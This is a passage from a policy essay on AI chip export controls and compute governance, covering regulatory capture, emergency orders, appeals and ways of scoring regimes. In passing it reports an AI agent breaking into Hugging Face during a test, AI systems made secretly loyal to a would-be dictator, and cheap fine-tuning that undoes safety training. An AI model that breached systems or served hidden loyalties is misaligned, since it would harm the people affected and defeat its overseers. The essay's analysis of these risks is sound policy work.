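### A price on permission

In return for export licences, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China. President Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had talked him down. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation implementing the arrangement.

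When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December, the government's cut went up. "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," he wrote in a post that Roll Call quotes. The following month the administration gave the payment a firmer legal basis by imposing a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

The 15% arrangement comes close to meeting all three parts of the test. ECRA states its purposes and forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The departure from those purposes is fairly clear, because paying 15% of the price did not change what the H20 could do for an army. If the chip was safe to sell, the companies should have received their licences for free. The president described his own part in setting the payment, which is evidence of influence. Nobody with an obvious right to sue had a reason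 to, since the companies that could complain about the fee were getting licences in return for it.

This is evidence that an officeholder used the control for revenue, but much weaker evidence that Nvidia captured the decision to sell. The administration argued that selling would lead Chinese developers to depend on American chips. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang were "key drivers" of that argument, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. But a company that persuades officials with an argument has not necessarily captured them, even when it profits.

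Lawmakers have also asked about a $25 million donation that Nvidia reportedly made towards a new White House ballroom. According to Representative Brian Mast, Huang testified that the White House had solicited the donation and that he considered it an honour to contribute (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). At a Senate hearing two days later, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang and his "friends in the Trump administration" of standing to profit from chip sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Unless someone shows that the donation affected a licence, it is only circumstantial evidence of capture.

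One advantage of the revenue shares is that the money goes to the Treasury. Stigler remarked that if national defence had been the real aim of the oil quotas, a tariff would have been more economical, because the public would have received the profits from excluding foreign oil. If the government is going to ration chip sales anyway, a charge at least prevents sellers from keeping all the profits from scarcity.

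A charge on chip sales can give the government a financial reason to keep approving them. At an assumed average price of $20,000, the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 would sell for $17.6 billion, and a 25% share would be worth $4.4 billion. An official who began to doubt the buyers would have to recommend giving up that money. The incentive has been mostly theoretical so far, since The Standard reports that Nvidia put its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres at close to zero in August 2026.

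### Listings as bargaining chips

In September 2025, BIS applied its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. This "Affiliates Rule" would have reached tens of thousands of companies. Less than two months later, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a deal in which China agreed to halt its restrictions on rare earth metal exports. BIS has since extended the suspension by two months.

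Teter, in *Out of Control* (2026), argues that this bargain shows national security was a pretext, because officials would not have traded the rule for an economic concession if security had really required it. She also thinks the rule fits its stated purpose badly. It would cover a half British-owned company if fifty listed companies shared the other half, though none of them would control it. But if a single listed firm held 49% of a company and thousands of small shareholders held the rest, the rule would not apply, though that firm might well have control.

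The argument is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to show that the bargain departed from ECRA's purposes, which include foreign policy. Missiles and fighter jets contain rare earth magnets, so a steady supply of the metals is a security interest as well as an economic one. A government can also think a rule useful and still trade it for something more useful.

The effect on individual listings is more troubling. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the United States held off listing more than 100 companies it had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The Commerce Department added nobody to the list between October 2025 and late November 2026. BIS's regulations require a listing to be based on specific facts about what a company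 has done or is likely to do. If trade talks determine when BIS acts on those facts, a company can't improve its position by behaving better, and a dangerous one may escape listing because the talks are going well.

### Megaspeed

In 2024, US authorities began investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The company denies breaking any law and says its business is legitimate and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified that as far as he knew Megaspeed had not diverted AI chips, according to AP's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*.

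Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the official timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

In November 2026, after press reports that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. According to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026), he said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Defense Department and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that the company should be listed, "but Commerce has the pen". Commerce listed Megaspeed and six companies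 linked to it on 23 November.

Was the delay a case of capture? The public purpose is easy to state, since the list exists partly to stop diversion. If Bessent is right, there was also a departure, because Commerce held back while other agencies thought the case was strong enough. What caused it is much less clear, and there are at least four explanations:

- *Nvidia's influence.* Democrats in Congress have opened an inquiry into whether the company swayed the Commerce Department's investigation.
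- *The truce with China.* Commerce listed nobody at all for about a year, so Megaspeed was waiting along with more than 100 others. Trump described the dispute inside his government as one between a side that "wants to be friendly with China" and a side that wants "a blowup".
- *The criminal case.* Prosecutors sometimes prefer a suspect to carry on as usual while they collect evidence.
- *Doubts about the evidence.* The departments' own statement speaks only of criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

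The truce explains the most with the fewest assumptions, though it covers only the last year or so of the investigation. Nvidia had also stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, so it had few sales left to protect, though it might still have wanted to avoid the publicity of a listing. A good test would be to compare Megaspeed with companies that Commerce investigated on similar evidence before October 2025. If Commerce promptly listed those without ties to Nvidia but spared Megaspeed, the suspicion would be much stronger.

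Commerce's wording of the listing has raised a similar question. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that it lacks "Footnote 4", a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. He suggested that this was either an oversight or a deliberate softening. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters little for the most important chips.

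Under the Entity List committee's rules, a majority of members can add a company. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Trade Representative has no seat. State, Defense and the Treasury would have been three of the five members, a majority. Either the committee never voted, the Treasury had no vote on this case, or the support was less firm than Bessent suggests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom congressional investigators are due to interview on 17 December, could presumably say which.

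### An exemption for American companies

The November 2026 rule lets US-headquartered companies bring advanced chips into Malaysia and four other countries without the licence that everyone else needs. The operator in Johor ordered 2,000 H100s, which would earn about $24 million in 90 days at the 2024 rental price used earlier if customers rented all of them. An American competitor in Johor with the same number of chips could start earning that money while the operator was still waiting for a licence from BIS.

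Stigler would recognise this as control over entry. It helps Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the best-connected companies in Washington, against local firms that have no political representation there. But there is also an ordinary security reason for the exemption. US prosecutors can charge an American company's executives, seize its assets and demand its records, so it has more to lose if its chips go missing.

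Some details of the rule favour the security explanation. The exemption requires monthly reports and does not cover large-scale rental to Chinese companies, a profitable business that a captured regulator might have left open. But a Japanese or Norwegian company cannot earn the exemption by accepting the same reports, inspections and penalties. A rule meant only to prevent diversion would probably have allowed this.

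The evidence about influence is almost entirely missing. BIS issued the rule without taking comments first, so no public file shows which companies asked for the exemption or what earlier drafts said. The exemption is therefore consistent with both explanations, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard nobody has shown capture.

### What might have helped

Fixed rules would have done most to prevent the revenue shares. If Congress had banned sales to China of any chip above 4,800 TPP and allowed all others without a licence, Nvidia could have sold the H20, at about 2,400 TPP, but not the H200, which has the same rating as the H100. The president would have had no permission to charge for in either case. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, objected to limits of this kind when he opposed the AI Overwatch Act, endorsing a post which complained that the bill would restrict the president's freedom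 to position the United States against China. He was right that discretion is useful in bargaining, but its usefulness also allows an officeholder to sell it.

Fixed rules can still be captured. In Stigler's lorry example, the weight limits in Texas and Louisiana were definite but still favoured the railways. A fixed rule moves the lobbying from individual licences to the drafting of the rule, where more people can at least see it.

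Published decisions would have helped most with Megaspeed. If the committee had to publish each agency's vote and reasons, the public would know whether Commerce overruled its colleagues, and why. Publishing a proposal before the listing would warn the company to stock up, so the committee should publish the record after the listing, or after a year if it decides not to list. For the revenue shares, the government simply needed to publish the agreements.

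An inspector general could find out what a published vote leaves out. Each large US department has one, who investigates waste and misconduct inside the department and can also demand documents from companies. In the Megaspeed case, an inspector general could read the messages between Commerce and Nvidia. Huang told lawmakers that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps, including with the president, so some messages may no longer exist. Requiring officials to log every contact with a company about a pending decision would make deletion matter less.

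Inspectors general are vulnerable to the officeholders they watch. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors.

Limits on moving between agency and industry would matter mainly for the exemption. US law bars former officials for life from representing a company in a specific case they handled personally, such as a licence application, but it does not treat a general rule as a specific case. An official who drafted the exemption could therefore leave government and advise a cloud company on how to use it, though senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old department. A two-year ban on working for any company that benefits from a rule one has drafted would cover this case, but it would also make it harder to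 hire people who understand chips. There is no public evidence that anyone who worked on the exemption had a job at such a company in mind. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this "revolving door" matters in AI policy so far, though several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

Whistleblower rewards pay people for telling the government what it would otherwise miss. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, and sent it to the House. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a whistleblower whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30% of the fine. BIS would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days, and employers could not punish staff for lawful reports. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive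 maker Seagate $300 million over sales to Huawei, and a whistleblower in a case that size could receive $30 million to $90 million.

If any of Megaspeed's suppliers or staff knew of diversion, the bill would have given them a strong reason to report it early, and BIS could not have ignored a credible report. But the authorities were already investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the bill sets a deadline only for opening an investigation, not for acting on it. It also rewards reports of illegal exports but not of improper influence, so a Commerce official who saw a company pressure the department would get no reward for reporting it. The bill is mainly a remedy for smuggling, and helps against capture only by making it harder for an agency to claim that it didn't know about illegal exports.

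### Is capture a reason not to regulate?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, a subtler and more lasting danger. Regulators need expertise, and the companies that have it also have a stake in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar argument against a central government regulator and adds that capture can happen without corruption.

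Part of this is clearly right, because nobody could have charged 15% for permission to sell the H20 if no permission had been needed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) discusses a commentary in which the economist Sam Peltzman points out that even useful rules can favour large companies. He mentions the requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones, and the 2010 US banking reforms, whose costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

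But the public may still be better off with captured rules than with none. In the conclusion to the 2014 book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where special interests make a regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, where they make it worse than nothing. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. Suppose a chip control prevents $10 billion of harm a year. If favouritism costs the public $2 billion a year, the control is weakly captured and worth repairing. If favouritism costs $12 billion, the control is strongly captured, and Congress should repeal it if it can't be repaired. Nobody has good figures for chip controls, so anyone who argues that capture does or doesn't justify repealing them is partly guessing.

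Abolition would not remove the influence of companies either. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared that companies would use their influence to get weak rules or none, so a lack of regulation may also result from capture. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can warn of capture to escape regulation, and the warning works best on people who already distrust large companies. Without export licensing, Nvidia would still choose which customers got scarce chips and would not have to give them reasons.

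The objection does count heavily against broad discretion, because a regulator that can make exceptions for anyone has many more favors to offer than one that applies a single published limit.

### Scores for resistance to capture

A regime scores one point for resistance to capture if its text leaves the gatekeeper little room to favour particular parties, and another if outsiders can see the gatekeeper's decisions and reasons well enough to notice favouritism.

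US export licensing scores 0 because BIS decides case by case and keeps applications confidential. ECRA's ban on fees is a sensible safeguard, but the 15% arrangement went ahead despite it.

The Chip Security Act's duty would apply to every exporter of covered chips, which leaves little room for favours. The Act is most open to capture in the choice of mechanism. If the Secretary of Commerce picked a standard that matched the technology Nvidia already uses, AMD and smaller designers would have to catch up.

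The duty to verify customers' identities would apply equally to all providers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so each could use a failed check as an excuse to turn away a competitor.

Buterin's pause switch scores 1 and comes close to 2. The three bodies have no exemptions to sell, but the optional public record of signatures would show only how each body acted, not what anyone had offered it.

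The treaty cap is the same for everyone, but it could still protect established companies. If they could keep using models they trained before the cap, no newcomer could lawfully train a competing one.

Under domestic licensing, a friendly official could bend a standard as vague as "safe enough", and large developers could more easily afford a costly application. But the licensing agency would have to take comments on its rules and defend its refusals in court, which would make much of its reasoning public.

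| Regime | Main opening for capture | What resists it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | Case-by-case licences and listings, which officials can price or trade | A ban on fees, which did not stop the 15% arrangement | 0 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Providers that compete with their own customers | The same identity checks for all providers | 1 |
| Chip Security Act | A mechanism that suits one chip designer | A duty that covers all exporters | 1 |
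| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whoever holds the update key | Depends on who that is and what they must publish | Unspecified |
| Buterin's pause switch | Pressure on any one of the three bodies | No way to exempt anyone | 1 |
| Treaty cap on training | Protection for models that already exist | One limit for every developer | 1 |
| Domestic licences | A vague safety standard and high application costs | Public comment and reasons that a court can test | 1 |

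## When the criteria conflict with each other or with effectiveness

A regime can fail one criterion by trying to meet another. An agency that waits for a developer's objections may act too late to stop a dangerous training run. If it publishes every refusal, outsiders can spot favouritism, but rivals can read the refused company's plans.

### Orders that bind first

The usual compromise in an emergency is an order that takes effect at once and lapses unless someone confirms it. How well this protects a developer depends on when the order lapses and who confirms it.

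The Center for AI Policy's model bill takes this approach. According to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the blogger thezvi (2024), the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or halt frontier AI work. The head of the new agency could act before the president did. Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, claimed in the libertarian magazine Reason that this official alone could shut down the frontier industry for six months. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the Center's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

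Even two months is longer than the hospitals' training run. The president also appoints the official whose order he would confirm, so the bill's first confirmation from outside the executive branch would come from Congress, perhaps a year later.

A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has shorter deadlines. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could start with a provisional order, and could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. Suppose a developer receives such an order and asks for a hearing two days later:

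| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order binds the developer |
| 2 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 32 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 39 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order |
| 129 | A final order issued on day 39 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

If the developer never asked for a hearing, the provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. He would also have to make a new finding, based on current facts, every time he renewed a final order. At the hearing, he would have to show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that it supports the order. An exporter appealing to BIS gets neither that disclosure nor that proof.

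But the Secretary, or someone he picks, would run the hearing about his own order. Except on constitutional questions, no court could intervene until he issued a final order, which in this example might be on day 39. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), instead proposes an emergency power "subject to prompt judicial review".

In an emergency, the US attorney general can start wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a warrant, but must apply to a special court within seven days and stop the tap if the court refuses. Similarly, a compute order could lapse after a week unless a judge found a reasonable basis for it, with the full hearing to follow.

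Courts have handled emergency rules on technical subjects before. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, can issue a standard that takes effect immediately, and is meant to replace it within six months. It issued nine of these between 1971 and 1983. Opponents challenged six in court, and only one survived intact. In November 2021 an appeals court suspended another, on Covid vaccination and testing, the day after OSHA published it. Judges can evidently move fast enough, but that record is alarming to anyone who thinks the next emergency might be real. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by keeping the order in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

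An emergency power also has to cover the right emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But that breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside such tests, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The FRONTIER Act would also cover development and internal use. It was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

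### Reasons that would reveal a source

In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had given him no chance to answer the case against him and no court could examine it. The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

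The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, read his reply and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU a second time. It accepted that most of the reasons were detailed enough to answer, but Kadi had answered them and the authorities had produced no evidence in response. The court said a single good reason could justify a listing if evidence supported it. If security prevented the authorities from showing Kadi their evidence, they could show it to the judges, who would decide how much weight to give material he had not seen. If the authorities withheld the evidence from the judges too, the court would decide the case without it.

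This would suit chip licences well. BIS may be unable to say that it intercepted a message, but it can usually say which customer it suspects and which group it thinks owns that customer. The operator in Johor needed only that information to correct the mistaken identity, but it had no judge who could require BIS to respond to the share register.

The drawback was how long it took. Kadi first won almost seven years after he was listed. By the time he won again, the UN had already taken him off its list after a review by a new office. The Security Council had created that office in 2009, partly because of his case.

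That office, the Ombudsperson, examines petitions from people on the UN's al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. It collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and recommends whether to keep the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee opposes it or one of them refers it to the Security Council. By contrast, a company stays on BIS's Entity List unless that list's committee unanimously agrees to remove it.

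By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had dealt with roughly 90 petitions. About two-thirds had succeeded, taking more than 50 people and over two dozen organisations off the list, and no government appears to have blocked a recommended removal. The Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified today, and some petitioners had changed their ways, so the success rate doesn't mean that two-thirds of the original listings were mistakes. The office also depends on governments to share their secrets, and a case usually takes most of a year. Still, its record shows that states will accept an outsider's view of secret evidence, even on terrorism.

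In certain security cases, Britain lets a lawyer with security clearance, called a "special advocate", read the secret evidence and argue in a closed hearing for the person excluded from it. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under "control orders", which could confine terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day, must be told at least enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.

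The system sometimes catches serious errors. In 2006 an advocate who happened to be working on two cases noticed that the Home Office had given contradictory accounts of the same false passport. Closed hearings can also deal with exports. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London held partly secret hearings, with special advocates, on a challenge to arms sales to Saudi Arabia. It ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by not assessing whether earlier Saudi air strikes in Yemen had broken humanitarian law, and told them to decide again. Ministers resumed licensing a year later.

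An advocate would be a poor substitute for telling the operator in Johor what the allegation is. Only the operator and its customer are likely to know that a company in Shenzhen has almost the same name, and the advocate could not ask them. It is probably best to disclose the allegation whenever possible, let a judge read the evidence behind it, and appoint an advocate where disclosing even the allegation would expose a source.

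### Publishing a refusal

Suppose BIS announced that it had refused the operator 2,000 H100s because of doubts about its largest customer. Competitors would learn how fast the operator was expanding, and its bank might call in a loan. The announcement would also name the customer, which had done nothing wrong. But if BIS published nothing, nobody could tell whether it treated the operator and its American neighbour alike.

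One remedy is to publish the decision with the sensitive parts redacted. The FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary publish every final order, with redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. He would have to describe the kind of information he had removed and justify removing it. That is better than unexplained redactions, but the Secretary would still decide what to redact, and he may have something to hide. Provisional orders would not be published, though Congress would receive a copy within three days.

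Another option is to publish totals. Britain releases quarterly figures on the export licences it grants and refuses, by destination and type of goods, without naming exporters. Such figures could show that refusals for Malaysia had doubled, but not that BIS was approving only the friends of a particular official. Totals can also reveal who applied. If only one company in a small country applied for AI chips that quarter, people in the trade would know which one it was.

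Publishing summaries of BIS's decisions after 12 months, or sooner if the applicant agrees, would help more. A company's plan to buy 2,000 chips is valuable to rivals for perhaps a year, after which the chips are either running or irrelevant. A company that suspects favouritism would often want its refusal made public. BIS would have to publish approvals on the same schedule, because outsiders can detect favouritism only by comparing approvals with refusals. It could leave innocent third parties out of the summaries permanently.

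### How much the criteria should weigh

None of the six criteria measures whether a regime works. An agency that offered everyone a hearing and an appeal would score well even if it granted every permit and so stopped nothing. How much effectiveness a government should sacrifice to do better on the criteria depends on what it fears most.

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues assumes that nobody might survive to correct the mistake of allowing a superintelligent AI. That is an argument for putting effectiveness first, because ordinary safeguards would then seem to guard against the wrong error. The model bill from the Center for AI Policy, for example, lets a developer take its case to a panel of three randomly chosen judges, then an appeal board, then the courts. Thezvi objects that this gives the developer several chances to cause the worst error, releasing a dangerous model,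 and that such a structure belongs in criminal law, where the worst error is punishing the innocent.

The strength of this objection depends on how bad the worst case is. Suppose an appeal board overturns 100 refusals and is right about 99 of them. If each wrongful refusal would have cost $10 million, the board saves $990 million. That outweighs the harm if the hundredth applicant does $500 million of damage, but not if the applicant ends civilisation. Shipping 2,000 H100s to Johor is surely closer to the first case, so the argument supports weak appeals for the largest training runs but not for most of what BIS does.

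Effectiveness can also conflict with privacy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the cheaters would be governments. A government could spread a forbidden training run over many sites of about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart doubt that signals such as power use would expose a state trying to hide its work. Until better hardware exists, they would rely on inspectors, cameras and repeating some computations in a data centre that both sides trust. They think one version of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years. Fitting it to existing chips would ease the conflict much sooner than waiting for new chips to replace old ones.

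Weak safeguards do not always make a regime more effective. A captured agency also makes wrongful approvals, and someone outside it has to be able to challenge them. In comments quoted by thezvi, Jules Robins praised the model bill for giving a second official legal standing to contest an agency head who is not cautious enough. Harsh rules can also lead people to evade them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes a warning from Sastry and colleagues that people are most likely to evade controls that severely affect their privacy or their access to chips.

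One position puts the risk of concentrated power first. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a leader with exclusive access to the best systems, or with systems secretly loyal to him, needs far fewer people. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing powerful models would itself create this danger by reserving them for governments and a few large companies.

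On this view, the emergency powers in the model bill look like part of the threat. A president could halt all private laboratories and seize their model weights, leaving the government with the only advanced systems still running. A lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI predicts that AI crises will be one way presidents acquire more emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government", the kind of exemption Buterin feared. People who hold this view would give most weight to plurality, expiry and resistance to capture, and accept slower decisions in return. Davidson and colleagues still accept regulation. They want audits for hidden loyalties, and they want several independent institutions to have access to the most capable systems.

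Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. They would put resilience first, strengthening defences where attacks arrive rather than restricting who can build a model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish advertising from fraud, but a mail filter can check the link inside the email. They also think that relying on keeping AI scarce makes the world brittle, because it gets no practice at coping before the controls fail. On this view, even perfectly accountable controls would leave the world brittle.

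Gomes offers some evidence for this. He cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training, and no compute threshold could catch that. He also notes that US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But he concludes that governments should put controls into the chips themselves, so he only partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor.

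### The facts in dispute

The three camps disagree about values less than one might expect. Each pair is divided by a question of fact.

People who put effectiveness first think a catastrophe is more likely to start with a developer nobody stopped than with an official nobody could overrule. People who fear concentrated power think the opposite. Both could happen, and the same person might reasonably change sides depending on who holds office.

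The choice between effectiveness and resilience depends on whether one bad model could do irreparable harm before defenders caught up. The Hugging Face breach provides some evidence for both sides. It happened before the model's release, so a licence to deploy would have come too late to prevent it, but the harm was far from catastrophic. More experience with such incidents should narrow this disagreement, unless the first very large one does too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

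Davidson and colleagues differ from Narayanan and Kapoor over how quickly a lead in AI turns into power over other people. Who controls the chips matters enormously if a group a year ahead could overwhelm an army. But if factories, courts and ministries would still slow the use of its inventions, rivals would have time to respond, and a compute gatekeeper would be just another regulator that needs oversight.

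### Adding scores or setting a minimum

Suppose one regime scores 2 on five of the six criteria and 0 on the other, while another scores 1 on all six. The first has the higher total, 10 to 6, but if a regime must score at least 1 on every criterion, the first fails and the second passes.

Giving some criteria more weight rarely changes which regime scores higher under a sum. If the weights add up to 1 and the criterion with the 0 has weight w, the lopsided regime scores 2(1 − w) and the even one scores 1. The even regime wins only if w is more than a half, so that one criterion outweighs the other five combined. The choice between a sum and a minimum therefore usually matters more than the choice of weights.

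Which of them is reasonable depends on how a bad decision gets through. Suppose a safeguard stops 60% of the bad decisions that reach it if it scores 2, 30% if it scores 1, and none if it scores 0. An honest mistake has to get past every safeguard in turn, but an abuser may be able to choose a route that only one safeguard covers.

| | Five 2s and one 0 | Six 1s |
|---|---|---|
| A bad decision must pass every safeguard | 1% get through | 12% get through |
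| An abuser picks the weakest route | 100% get through | 70% get through |

BIS's confusion of two customers is the kind of mistake shown in the top row. A chance to answer might have corrected it. If that failed, an appeal, a second gatekeeper or a one-year limit on refusals might have done so. When the main worry is error by well-meaning officials, strong safeguards can make up for a missing one, so adding scores makes sense. Adding scores also suits a choice between two drafts of the same bill when both would be easy to amend later.

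A president who wants to sell licences will exploit whichever criterion the regime is weakest on. Generous hearings for exporters would not have prevented the 15% arrangement, because the exporters were getting what they wanted. Where people might abuse a control deliberately, or where it would be hard to repeal, a minimum score on each criterion is safer than a total. For a permanent regime, it seems best to require a score of at least 1 on every criterion and use the total only to rank the regimes that pass.

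An emergency order may need an exception that lets it score 0 on contestability for its first few days, because warning the developer could defeat the order's purpose. That is tolerable if the order expires within a week unless a judge confirms it, since anyone abusing the exception would then have only a week to do so.
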